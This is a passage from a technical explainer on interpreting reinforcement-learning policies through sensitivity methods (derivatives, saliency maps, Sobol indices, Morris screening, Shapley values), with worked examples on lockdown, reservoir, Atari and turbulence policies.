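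The derivatives come from automatic differentiation at 800 randomly generated states rather than states from the policy's own operation. Pressure had the largest average derivative in all four versions. With one compressor, the policy responded to almost nothing else. With three compressors, the first forecast value came second, later forecast values mattered less, and the compressors' own levels mattered little.

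Pressure's lead may come partly from its units. The researchers rescaled the inputs, but not to the same spread. In their plots for one version, rescaled pressure runs from about −0.3 to 0.3, while the forecast goes up to about 1. A derivative measures the effect per unit, and one unit is more than the whole range of pressure. The compressor levels have a different problem. One of the three compressors can only be on or off, so the derivative for its level describes a tiny change from "off" toward "on" that never happens.

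The researchers ran two other analyses on the same policies. In the first, they held pressure at one of five values and swept the demand forecast from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. The output rose with demand, as it should. The curve was smooth with one compressor but had jumps with three, which the researchers interpreted as further machines switching on. The second analysis used Shapley values, which compare the policy's output with its output on a set of reference states. These gave largely the same ranking as the derivatives, with pressure still first but by a smaller margin. The exception was the version with a three-step forecast, where one compressor's level had a larger average Shapley value than the first forecast, although the derivatives ranked that forecast above all the compressor levels.

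This agreement is some evidence that the derivative code is correct, since a mistake would probably have caused a mismatch. It is weaker evidence about how the policy behaves in the factory, because the Shapley values also came from randomly generated states. If many of those states combine values that never occur together in operation, both rankings have the same flaw. The sweeps have a similar weakness, since three of their five pressures are above the 8-bar limit that the trained policy stays within.

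### Changing one input at a time

A sweep needs no derivatives, and neither does the simplest related method, which changes one input by a fixed fraction of its range and records how the output changes. Benechehab, Attia El Hili and colleagues (2024) describe this method with a step of 10% in *Zero-Shot Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Large Language Models*. They applied it to the function that predicts a simulated robot's next state, not to a policy, and found that most quantities depended mainly on their own previous value. They also warned that a result for a single time step may not hold over longer periods.

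For a policy, the recipe becomes

$$\Delta_k(o) = f(o + 0.1\,R_k\,e_k) - f(o),$$

where $R_k$ is the range of input $k$ over the states the policy visits. If the infected share runs from 0 to 2% during the epidemic and the recovered share from 0 to 30%, the steps are 0.2 and 3 percentage points. This deals with the problem of units, at least roughly, because each input moves by the same fraction of what it actually does. With eight inputs and 1,000 recorded states, the analysis takes 9,000 runs of the network, a matter of seconds for a small one. It also works when the analyst can query the policy but has no access to its weights.

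A finite change to an input can produce an impossible state. For example, lowering the infected share by 0.2 points near the start of an epidemic may make it negative. Changes of any size, even infinitesimal ones, also fail to account for the links between the compartments.

### Plotting the decisions of a lockdown policy

With two inputs at a time, the results fit in a picture. An early pandemic study, Khadilkar, Ganu and Seetharam (2020), in *Optimising Lockdown Policies for Epidemic Control using Reinforcement Learning*, explained its policy this way. The researchers simulated 640 Indian districts, and once a week the policy decided for each one whether to lock it down. It had eight inputs:

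- the district's population
- the shares of the district's people who were symptomatic, recovered and dead
- the symptomatic share in the whole country
- the number of potentially infectious people who might arrive from elsewhere
- the recent growth in symptomatic cases, in the district and nationally

The network's two hidden layers, of 12 and 8 units, turned its inputs into two value estimates, one for locking down and one for staying open. It had only 230 parameters, but nobody could work out a lockdown rule by reading them.

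Khadilkar and colleagues plotted the policy's decisions against the symptomatic populations of the country and the district. Decisions to stay open clustered where both were close to zero. Lockdowns became more common as either rose, and the policy was more sensitive to cases within the district. A district with no symptomatic cases stayed open regardless of the national figure. Open and lockdown decisions overlapped in part of the plot, which the researchers took as a sign that the other inputs matter too.

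The plot shows a threshold and an interaction between two inputs, neither of which would appear in a table of average derivatives. But its points are decisions from simulated epidemics, in which the other six inputs varied along with the two on the axes. A district with many cases usually also has fast-growing cases, so the plot doesn't show which of the two led to the lockdown.

Nor does the overlap have to come from other inputs. During simulation, this policy chose at random, with a probability that depended on the two value estimates:

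$$P(\text{lockdown}) = \frac{e^{5v_0}}{e^{5v_0} + e^{5v_1}}$$

If the estimated value of locking down is only 0.1 higher than that of staying open, the policy locks down 62% of the time and stays open 38% in the same state. Plotting the probability of locking down instead of the sampled decision would remove this source of overlap. Computing this probability on a grid, with the other six inputs held at stated values, would also isolate the effect of the two inputs on the axes, although some grid points would be unrealistic inputs.

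Khadilkar and colleagues presented the plot as support for their claim that the algorithm is "not a black box", and left more sophisticated visualization to future work. The finding about districts without cases would be the easiest to check, by setting the district's symptomatic share to zero, varying the other seven inputs over their ranges, and seeing whether the policy ever orders a lockdown.

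### Blurring parts of an image

When a policy observes images, a list of inputs and their sensitivities is of little use, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Researchers therefore display the sensitivities as a saliency map, a picture that highlights the regions to which the output responds. The first such maps for agents used plain derivatives, and people found them hard to interpret. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) suggests that this is because moving an image in the direction of the derivative tends to produce an unrealistic image, so the derivative describes the response to a change that has no physical meaning.

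They blurred a small region instead. To probe a location $(i,j)$ in a frame $I_t$, they replaced the value of every pixel $q$ with a mixture of its original and its blurred value:

$$I'_t(q) = m_{ij}(q)\,\tilde I_t(q) + \bigl[1 - m_{ij}(q)\bigr]\,I_t(q)$$

Here $\tilde I_t$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and the weight $m_{ij}(q)$ is largest at $(i,j)$ and fades out around it. Near the chosen location the result is blurred, and elsewhere it is the original. If the ball in a game of Pong is there, the policy becomes less certain of its position. The saliency of the location is half the squared change in the policy's action scores $\pi_u$:

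$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ stands for all frames so far and $I'_{1:t}$ for the same sequence with only the latest frame blurred. The researchers repeated this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes about 256 blurred copies of an 80-by-80 frame. They made a second map in the same way from the agent's value estimate. Greydanus and colleagues note that the difference inside the formula approximates a derivative in the direction from the original frame toward the blurred one. In that sense the method is a one-at-a-time analysis for regions of a picture.

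The squaring removes the sign, so a map shows that the ball matters but not which way it makes the policy move the paddle. Because the formula uses scores, it can also assign saliency to a region when blurring it doesn't change the policy's behavior. Adding the same constant to every score leaves a softmax policy's action probabilities unchanged, but if blurring a region raised all six scores of a six-action policy by 2, the formula would give that region a saliency of 12. The researchers chose scores over probabilities because the maps came out sharper.

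Their Pong agent won with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the agent set up the shot, the map highlighted little except its own paddle, not even the ball. They inferred that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that worked against this one predictable opponent. However, the agent has a memory of earlier frames, and blurring the ball in the latest frame doesn't remove it from those. An agent that tracks the ball from memory could therefore produce the same map. Other researchers have since run experiments to test such interpretations of saliency maps.

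### Flat regions and the size of the step

All these measures describe the neighborhood of a state, and they can miss an input that settles the action. The lockdown policy of Khadilkar and colleagues provides an example without any sharp threshold. Write $p$ for its probability of locking down. Then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial o_k} = 5\,p\,(1-p)\,\frac{\partial (v_0 - v_1)}{\partial o_k}.$$

At $p = 0.5$ the factor in front is 1.25, and at $p = 0.99$ it is about 0.05. In a district with a severe outbreak, the derivative for local cases is therefore close to zero because local cases already almost fully determine the action. Differentiating the gap between the value estimates, $v_0 - v_1$, avoids this problem, though it can recur if hidden units are on flat parts of their activation functions.

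When a policy has a true threshold, finite steps detect the jump that derivatives miss. The toy government that switches from level 3 to level 8 at 2% infected has an average derivative of zero. Suppose the infected share is spread evenly between 0 and 4%. A step of 0.2 percentage points then crosses the threshold from 5% of the states and raises the level by five in each, so the average change is 0.25 levels, or 1.25 per percentage point. A step of 0.4 points also gives 1.25 per percentage point. This average is correct, but the measured change is still zero at any single state more than one step from the threshold.

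Another approach measures how far a state is from the nearest state where the policy chooses a different action. *STACHE* computes this distance exactly for policies with discrete inputs by searching outward from a state one unit change at a time. It collects every connected state in which the action stays the same and records where the action first changes. In a game where a taxi has to fetch a passenger, the region for one of the trained policy's decisions to pick the passenger up contained only three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one unit changed the action. The region for a decision to drive south contained 125 states. A derivative-like measure would give zero in the interior of that region without showing how large it is. The search takes a lot of computation when regions are large, and the distance depends on what the analyst counts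 as one unit of change.

The ranking of the inputs can also change with the size of the step. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) used a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward and observes 11 quantities about its own body. They added a constant error to one quantity at a time, for whole episodes, and recorded the average total reward over 20 episodes, which was 3,548 without any error.

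| Error added | Height | Torso angle | Torso angular velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,283 | 3,581 | 3,476 |
| 0.2 | 2,169 | 3,576 | 3,396 |
| 0.3 | 1,501 | 3,469 | 1,627 |
| 0.4 | 1,094 | 3,584 | 415 |

For errors of up to 0.3, an error in the height reduced the reward more than an error in any of the other 10 inputs. At 0.4, an error in the torso's angular velocity reduced it more than an error in the height, although an error of 0.1 in the angular velocity had reduced the reward by only 2%. No derivative at the original states could have predicted this. The table shows the reward rather than the action, so its values depend on both the policy's response and the robot's tendency to fall over. Comparisons between inputs also depend on units, since 0.1 means different things for a height and for a speed.

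Chen and colleagues then solved the inverse problem. They fixed the loss of reward they would tolerate and computed how large an error to allow in each input in each state. If the policy is sensitive to an input in a given state, the allowed error is small. These limits are useful to an engineer choosing sensors. They also show how sensitivity depends on the state, since a robot about to fall can tolerate less error than a stable one.

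### Sensitive directions without a name

Each input can seem unimportant when changed alone, even if the policy is extremely sensitive to changes in all of them together. Suppose an image has 6,400 pixels and the derivative of some score with respect to each pixel is 0.01 or −0.01. Raising one pixel by 0.01 changes the score by 0.0001. If every pixel moves by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 0.64. A random change of the same overall size typically changes the score by only 0.008, because most of its effects cancel. Both changes look like faint noise to a person, but the coordinated one has 80 times the effect, a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixels.

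*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz 2022) defines a direction as highly sensitive if a small shift along it greatly reduces the agent's expected return while random shifts of equal size do not. Korkmaz computed such a direction from a single frame of an Atari game and added it to every frame of a different run. On a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the worst possible play), random noise reduced performance by 0.03 to 0.08 in six games, while the computed directions reduced it by 0.52 to 1. Directions computed with a second method caused a negligible loss in one game and a total loss in another.

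Directions computed in one game often worked in another. They also harmed policies that had gone through adversarial training, which exposes a policy to such disturbances to make it resistant. In one game, 71% of the altered decisions shifted toward the same action. Korkmaz argues from this that the directions correspond to features the policies use to choose actions. If so, they are input sensitivities, but nobody can translate them into "the ball" or "the paddle", so an explanation made only of nameable objects leaves them out.

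*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) found that ordinary changes to the image can do damage comparable to that of adversarial ones, without any knowledge of the policy. In one game, rotating the frames by 1.4 degrees eliminated nearly all of the policy's score. The rotated frame shows the same objects in almost the same places, so the variables a person would list have barely changed. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark, produced saliency maps by covering parts of the image to see where the policies were sensitive. Under adversarial changes, some maps shifted from the relevant objects to the background, even though the frame looked nearly the same.

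A policy with few inputs is much less exposed. For eight inputs with equal derivatives, the advantage of a coordinated change over a random one is the square root of 8, about 2.8. Combinations can still matter there, and Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives a way to find them. At each visited state she computed the vector $g_i$ of derivatives that most quickly moves the policy away from its chosen action, and then averaged the products of these vectors with themselves:

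$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\, g_i^{\top}$$

The diagonal of this matrix holds each input's average squared derivative, which measures the policy's sensitivity to that input alone. The off-diagonal entries show which inputs' derivatives tend to be large together. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction along which the policy is most sensitive on average.

In Atari games, adversarially trained policies still had such directions, but in different parts of the image from those of ordinary policies. In two of three games, their sensitivity also varied more from one moment to the next. The different locations are consistent with the earlier result that the two kinds of policy share harmful directions, since a shift can do harm without following the most sensitive direction. The most sensitive direction was not always stable, even for an unchanged policy. When Korkmaz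 compared separate runs under identical conditions, the direction from one run captured 99% of the maximum sensitivity in the other for Freeway, but only 49% for Pong.

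## Which inputs account for the variation in a policy's actions over time

The input a policy responds to most steeply may not be the one that most influences its actions, as the comparison of infections and recoveries by standard deviation showed. Suppose a lockdown policy's stringency level rises by 0.1 for each additional percentage point of the population infected and falls by 0.01 for each additional percentage point vaccinated. If the standard deviation over the epidemic is 1 percentage point for the infected share and 30 for the vaccinated share, a typical change in infections moves the level by 0.1 and a typical change in vaccinations moves it by 0.3.

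To express this as shares of a total, analysts use the variance, the square of the standard deviation, because the variances of independent contributions add up and their standard deviations do not. Infections contribute $(10 \times 0.01)^2 = 0.01$ and vaccinations $(-1 \times 0.3)^2 = 0.09$. The total is 0.10, so the variance shares are 10% and 90%. If the vaccinated share had stayed at its average, the variance of the stringency level would have been 90% lower.

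Squaring exaggerates the differences between inputs, so vaccinations move the level three times as much as infections but account for nine times as much of the variance. These shares of variance also describe only the period they were calculated from. If a new variant pushed the infected share 20 points above its average, the level would rise by 2, while vaccinations can never move it by more than 1. The slope is more useful when preparing for an outbreak worse than any so far.

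For a policy with many inputs and a curved response, the simplest version of this calculation treats the policy as a flat surface around one state:

$$\operatorname{Var}(f) \approx \sum_a \sum_b \frac{\partial f}{\partial o_a}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial o_b}\,\operatorname{Cov}(o_a, o_b)$$

When $a$ and $b$ are the same input, the term is the squared slope times the input's variance, as in the example. The other terms are zero if the inputs vary independently. If they don't, each of these terms involves two inputs, so the inputs' shares become ambiguous. *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis With Dependent Variables* (Gao, Sahin and Vrugt, 2023) addresses this problem with a decomposition based on covariances.

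### Four reservoirs above Hanoi

Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *What Is Controlling Our Control Rules*, studied policies that set how much water to release from four large reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin. The reservoirs generate electricity, supply farms and cities, and protect Hanoi from floods. These purposes conflict because a full reservoir produces more power but has less room for floodwater. Water managers tend to prefer simple fixed rules, partly because they find optimized policies hard to interpret. The researchers wanted to show what information such policies use, and when.

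Reed (2018), in *Conflict, Coordination & Control*, a talk on the same work, described the method and results in detail. The government's guidelines for the reservoirs are if-then rules. In the dry season, for example, the Tuyen Quang reservoir releases nothing if its storage is below a target, and otherwise releases a fixed minimum. The optimized policies replace such rules with a sum of bell-shaped functions:

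$$u^k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^k \exp\left[-\sum_j \frac{(x_j - c_{ij})^2}{b_{ij}^2}\right]$$

Here $u^k$ is the release from reservoir $k$ and $x_j$ is one of seven inputs. Four are the amounts of water stored in the reservoirs, one is a forecast of the water level at Hanoi, and two encode the time of year as a sine and a cosine. Each bell has a center $c_{ij}$ and a width $b_{ij}$ for every input, and a weight $w_i^k$ for every reservoir.

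An evolutionary algorithm tuned these numbers by simulating many candidates, keeping the best and varying them. It produced a range of policies, each with a different balance between hydropower, water shortages and flooding. The policies used the same information as the guidelines and did better than them on every objective.

The slope of such a policy follows from differentiating the formula:

$$\frac{\partial u^k}{\partial x_a} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2(x_a - c_{ia})}{b_{ia}^2}\, w_i^k \exp\left[-\sum_j \frac{(x_j - c_{ij})^2}{b_{ij}^2}\right]$$

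A single bell is flat at its center, steepest at about 0.7 widths from it, and nearly flat again far away. As the reservoirs fill and empty over the year, the state moves across the bells and the policy's sensitivities change. The researchers simulated each policy for 1,000 years. For each day, they combined the slopes with the variances and covariances of the inputs to divide up the variance of the release. The guidelines have jumps instead of smooth slopes, so for these they replaced the slopes with the effect of small steps up and down.

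The policy that was best at preventing floods relied on different information in different seasons to set the release from the Hoa Binh reservoir. During the flood season of wet years, Hoa Binh's own storage explained most of the variance in the release. Storage at the Son La reservoir became important as the dry season approached, and the forecast for Hanoi became important as the flood season approached again. In dry years with little hydropower, the influence of Son La's storage disappeared, except when the dry season was especially dry.

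The policy that was best for hydropower was more sensitive to storage at Tuyen Quang, one of the smaller reservoirs. According to Reed, the policy filled the largest reservoirs regardless and responded only to changes in the smaller ones. In dry years, it relied more on forecasts.

Under the official guidelines, the Hoa Binh release did not vary for long periods, because no condition in the rules switched between true and false. Variance shares are undefined on those days, since there is no variance to divide. When the release did vary, Hoa Binh's storage accounted for almost all of the variance, and Son La's storage occasionally contributed.

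Analyzing each day separately cannot show how much a policy relies on the calendar. On any given day, the date is the same in every simulated year, so it has no variance and accounts for none of the variation in the policy's actions. Such an analysis would also have missed the most useful finding about the pandemic governors, their strong response to elapsed time, which can only be found by comparing different days.

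Reed also interpreted the results as evidence that the reservoirs were reacting as one system, because the sensitivities of all four releases in the best hydropower policy had a very similar structure. Some of this similarity is inevitable, since the formula uses bells with the same centers and widths for every reservoir and only the weights differ. With a single bell, the four releases would have identical variance shares every day, whatever the algorithm had found. The contrast with the guidelines is better evidence of coordination, because under the guidelines the release at Tuyen Quang depended only on the storage there and could not respond to water building up elsewhere.

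### When a dam uses a forecast

A policy can also have a low sensitivity to an input because it cannot act on the information. At the Conowingo Dam on the lower Susquehanna River in the United States, for example, inflow forecasts can lose all their value when physical or legal limits determine the release, such as a minimum water level or the threshold for opening the spillway, particularly during extreme events. If the dam already has to let everything through, a forecast of more water does not change the release. The value of the forecasts also varies greatly depending on whether the operating policy emphasizes hydropower or environmental objectives.

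In such a case, the result depends on which output is analyzed. The release a policy requests may still vary with the forecast when the release the dam can deliver does not. Only an analysis of the requested release describes the policy separately from the dam.

Other researchers choose the information while designing the policy, instead of analyzing its use afterward. Zaniolo, Giuliani and Castelletti, in *Policy Representation Learning for multiobjective reservoir policy design with different objective dynamics*, select a different set of inputs for each trade-off between objectives. *Reinforcement Learning of Multi Timescale Forecast Information for Designing Operating Policies* (2025) presents a method that learns, while designing the policy, which of several forecasts are most valuable. Both approaches fit the Red River and Conowingo finding that the useful information depends on what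 the policy is for. Later analysis is still needed, since a policy may use a selected input in only a few situations.

### Interactions and Sobol indices

Reed's talk reports that "interactions" between inputs were significant in the best hydropower policy. These are the covariance terms in the formula, which can be large even if the policy simply adds up the effects of its inputs. Statisticians usually say that two inputs interact only when the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

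Suppose a government sets level 8 when infections are high and hospital beds are scarce, and level 4 otherwise. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. The level is then 8 a quarter of the time, and its variance is 3. The average level is 6 when infections are high and 4 when they are low. These two averages have a variance of 1, so infections alone account for a third of the total. Hospital beds alone account for another third. The last third comes from the combination of the two inputs, so neither accounts for it alone.

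Sobol indices, which take their name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol, make this calculation general. The first-order index is the share of the variance that an input explains by itself:

$$S_k = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid o_k]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

The numerator is the variance of the average output once $o_k$ is known. The total index adds every interaction that involves the input:

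$$S_k^{T} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid o_{\sim k}]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

$o_{\sim k}$ means all inputs except $o_k$. The total index is the share of the variance that remains unexplained, on average, when all the other inputs are known. In the example it is two thirds for each input. The two total indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. The decomposition behind these indices splits the variance into a part for each input, each pair, each group of three and so on. *Information fusion and machine learning for sensitivity analysis using physics knowledge* (2026) gives it for mutually independent inputs, the case in which the parts add up exactly to the total variance.

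An input can have a first-order index of zero and still strongly affect the policy's actions. In the small invented network from the previous section, a rise in infections tightened the measures in some states and loosened them in others. Suppose the network's two inputs are independent, and each is equally likely to be average, one standard deviation above average, or one standard deviation below. The indices are then as follows.

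| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 0% | 55% |
| Recovered | 45% | 100% |

The average level is 5 at every infected share because the effects of high and low recovery cancel, so the first-order index for infections is zero. Yet nobody could predict more than 45% of the variance without knowing the infected share. A first-order approximation around the average state would not show this either, because the slope for infections is zero there.

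### Estimating the indices

A direct calculation of the first-order index requires two nested loops. The outer loop fixes one input at many values, and the inner loop averages the output over random values of the other inputs. With 1,000 repetitions in each loop, the calculation requires eight million runs of the policy for eight inputs.

Researchers avoid most of this work with a scheme called pick-freeze. They draw two independent lists of $N$ states, A and B. For each input $k$, they make a third list by copying A and replacing only input $k$ with its values from B. Corresponding states in this mixed list and in B have nothing in common except input $k$, so if their outputs tend to be high or low together, that input must be responsible. Corresponding states in the mixed list and in A differ only in input $k$, so any difference in their outputs comes from it. Writing $A^{(k)}$ for the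 mixed list, the estimates are

$$S_k \approx \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(f(B),\, f(A^{(k)})\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}, \qquad S_k^{T} \approx \frac{\operatorname{mean}\bigl[f(A) - f(A^{(k)})\bigr]^2}{2\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

For $D$ inputs and $N$ states per list, this takes $N(D+2)$ runs, or 10,000 runs for eight inputs and 1,000 states. Estimating the interaction of every pair of inputs as well takes $N(2D+2)$ runs, the sample size in *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025). With the same inputs and states, that is 18,000 runs, which a small policy network can do in seconds.

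The estimates are noisy, especially for inputs that have little effect. *Learning to Choose* (2026) includes a test on a standard function with 15 inputs and known indices. Even with a sample size of 25,000, the method returned negative first-order indices for eight inputs, whose true values were below 0.004. A true first-order index cannot be negative. Such an estimate is best read as "too small to measure", and ranking these inputs by their estimates is not meaningful.

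### Morris screening

If each run takes a lot of computation, analysts can use a less demanding method named after the statistician Max Morris. It starts at a random state and changes each input once, one at a time, by a fixed step, keeping the earlier changes. Each step gives an elementary effect, the change in the output divided by the step size.

A path through $D$ inputs takes $D+1$ runs, and the analyst repeats it from perhaps 20 random starting points, which makes 180 runs for eight inputs. The average size of an input's effects measures how much the input matters, and their spread shows whether its effect depends on the state. In the invented network, the effects of infections would be positive in some places and negative in others, so their signed average would be about zero but their spread would be clear. The method does not distinguish spread caused by an interaction from spread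 caused by a curved response to that one input. It ranks the inputs but does not give the percentage of the variation due to each.

The computing time saved by Morris screening hardly matters for a policy network that runs in microseconds, but it does matter when every run is a long simulation, for example if the output of interest is flood damage instead of the day's release. Rougé, Reed and colleagues (2021) chose the method for this reason in *Coordination and control*, which analyzes a 128-reservoir model of the upper Snake River basin in the western United States. They varied the parameters of the reservoirs' release rules, not the inputs, and tracked the effects on river flow over time. Farther downstream, the flow depended more on releases from upstream reservoirs and less on the parameters of the local rules.

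Derivatives offer another shortcut. If an input is spread evenly over a range of length 1, its total index cannot exceed

$$\frac{1}{\pi^2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\partial f/\partial o_k)^2\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

If this upper limit is close to zero, the input is unimportant even when interactions are included. A large limit doesn't show that the input is important, because the true index may be far lower. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) used such derivative-based limits, with 10,000 sampled points, to help choose which physical parameters of a pendulum on a cart to randomize during training.

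### A policy for simulated turbulence

The pendulum analysis concerns the simulator, and other recent work uses Sobol indices with learned policies without varying the observations. For example, *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates* (2025) divides the variance of a policy's action probabilities among the sources of uncertainty in the reward. This shows how the policy might have differed under another reward, but not which inputs the trained policy responds to.

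Guan, Amoudruz and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence*, applied the indices to the inputs of policies trained by reinforcement learning. Climate and weather models are too coarse to represent small eddies, so they use a formula for the eddies' effect on the larger flow. The researchers trained a policy to adjust a coefficient in that formula for a simplified two-dimensional flow. The policy observes how much of the flow's swirling motion occurs at each length scale the simulation can represent, which gives it about 15 to 127 inputs, depending on the test case.

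The largest scales had the highest indices in every case, followed by the smallest represented scales, while those in between contributed little. Guan and colleagues consider this physically sensible because the large scales contain over 92% of the kinetic energy and the smallest ones exchange energy directly with the eddies that the simulation leaves out. The explanation is plausible, but the large scales may have a high index either because the policy responds steeply to them or because they vary more than the others. Reporting the average slopes and the standard deviations alongside the indices would distinguish the two.

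An earlier version of the policies had five more inputs, which described the flow at each location. Their first-order indices were nearly zero, so the researchers concluded that the policy did not depend on them and removed them. But inputs that matter only in combination with others can also have first-order indices near zero, as the invented network shows. A total index near zero would have justified the conclusion. Policies with and without the five inputs reproduced the statistics of the flow about equally well, so a good policy does not need them, but the original policies may still have used them.

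### Where the states come from

The results of all these methods depend heavily on the distribution of states used. In the example at the start of this section, infections accounted for 10% of the variance in the policy's actions. If an analyst instead samples the infected and vaccinated fractions of the population evenly from 0 to 1, infections contribute a variance of 8.33 and vaccinations 0.083, so infections account for 99%. The policy is the same, but in half of the sampled states more than 50% of the population is infected at once. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities*, a study of the Colorado River basin, raises the same concern about planning models, where assuming that inputs are independent and evenly spread could change which factors seem most important.

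Using the states that occur when the policy runs avoids such absurd samples, but the policy partly determines which states occur. For example, a second government could always be stricter than the original and a third always more lenient, with policies that differ from the original only by a constant. All three keep the same slopes, 10 for infections and −1 for vaccinations. The strict government prevents large waves, so its infected share varies little, while the lenient one goes through severe waves. Vaccination proceeds the same way under all three.

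| Government | Standard deviation of infected share | Variance from infections | Variance from vaccinations | Share of infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.003 | 0.0009 | 0.09 | 1% |
| Original | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% |
| Lenient | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 50% |

All three governments respond identically to any given change in infections. The strict government's share is low because it keeps infections steady. A report based on these shares might wrongly state that the strict government ignores infections and the lenient one watches them closely.

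The same ambiguity affects the Red River results. If the best hydropower policy keeps the largest reservoirs full, their storage hardly varies, so it can explain little of the variance in releases even if the policy would react sharply to a drop. The finding that the policy responds only to the smaller reservoirs may therefore reflect the water levels it maintains as much as the formula it uses. Checking the policy's slopes for the large reservoirs would resolve the ambiguity.

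The environment can change the distribution too. *Conflict, Coordination, & Control* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2021), a later talk on the basin, tested policies in 1,000 alternative futures with different river flows and water demands. The average flow and its variation from year to year were the main causes of failures in flood protection. More variable flow would tend to make storage more variable, and so change the variance shares even if the policy's formula stayed the same.

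The influence of simulator parameters also depends on the policy. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared two learned controllers for a pendulum on a cart. Without control, gravity and the pendulum's length strongly influenced the motion. The controllers reduced the effect of some parameters, and some parameters ranked differently between the two controllers.

To tell whether two policies differ in their responses or only in the states they visit, an analyst can record the states from both and compute each policy's shares on both sets. On any common set of states, the three governments in the table would have identical shares. If two policies' shares differ on the same states, the policies must respond differently. However, the strict government's policy may never have been trained on waves as bad as the lenient government's worst, so its responses to them may be arbitrary.

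## Shapley values for a policy's actions, returns and value estimates

A variance share covers a whole period, but people often want to know about one decision, such as why a policy closed the schools last Monday. The derivatives for that day may not explain it. Suppose a policy closes schools only if infections are high and vaccination is low. On a day well past both thresholds, both derivatives are zero, yet the schools would have stayed open if either condition had failed.

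The Shapley value measures how much an observer's expectation of the output changes as the observer learns the inputs one at a time. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, an observer who knows the policy but none of today's figures expects a closure with probability 0.25. Learning that infections are high raises this to 0.5, and then learning that vaccination is low raises it to 1, so infections contribute 0.25 and vaccination 0.5. In the opposite order, the two contributions swap. The average over both orders is 0.375 for each input, and these averages sum to 0.75, the full increase from 0.25 to 1.

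### The formula and its axioms

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this calculation in 1953 for dividing a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. In an explanation of a policy, the players are the inputs. A characteristic function $v(C)$ gives the output to expect when only the inputs in the set $C$ are known. With $n$ inputs in the full set $F$, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr].$$

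The bracket is the change that input $i$ makes when it joins the inputs in $C$. The fraction in front is the share of all $n!$ orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $C$ come before $i$.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the formula with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two do together. Each party therefore creates a majority when it joins second, which happens in a third of the orders, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3. The number of seats matters only because it determines which coalitions win.

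Four axioms single out this formula:

- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same difference to every set of other inputs get the same value.
- Nullity: an input that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Linearity: if one characteristic function is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The school example shows how the axioms determine the Shapley values. Its characteristic function is the sum of a constant 0.25, 0.25 if infections are known, 0.25 if vaccination is known, and another 0.25 if both are known. Nullity and efficiency assign the second term to infections and the third to vaccination. Symmetry splits the last term equally between them, and linearity adds the results, which gives $0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375$ for each input. Every characteristic function is a sum of such terms, one for each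 group of inputs, so the axioms always determine the Shapley values uniquely.

Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Dividing the total equally among all inputs satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity but violates nullity. If a policy had ten inputs and used only one, an equal division would assign 90% of the total to inputs that the policy ignores.

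### What the number means

A Shapley value can be positive for an input to which the policy responds negatively. If a policy adds up the effects of independent inputs, the value of input $k$ is its slope times the distance of the input from its average:

$$\phi_k = w_k\,(o_k - \bar o_k)$$

In the previous section's first example, stringency rose by 0.1 for each additional percentage point infected. On a day when the infected share is one point below average, infections have a Shapley value of −0.1. The value is negative because the low infected share makes the measures looser than usual, even though the policy tightens when infections rise. The slope shows how stringency would change if infections rose.

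The school policy's values in all four possible states show a second property.

| Infections | Vaccination | Schools | Value for infections | Value for vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | closed | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| high | high | open | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| low | low | open | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| low | high | open | −0.125 | −0.125 |

The four states are equally common, and each column of values averages zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that the Shapley values for an action's probability always average zero over the states the policy visits, provided that the characteristic function uses those same states. They cancel because they measure deviations from an average. A summary therefore has to average something else, usually the absolute values, which average 0.25 for both inputs here. Taking absolute values loses the sign, as it does with derivatives.

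The Shapley values also depend on how often each condition occurs. If infections were high only 10% of the time, an observer who hadn't seen the day's figures would expect a closure with probability 0.05. On a closing day, the Shapley value would then be 0.675 for infections and 0.275 for vaccination. The policy and the day's figures are unchanged, but the rarer condition now accounts for more of the difference between the closure and its expected probability.

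### Actions, returns and value estimates

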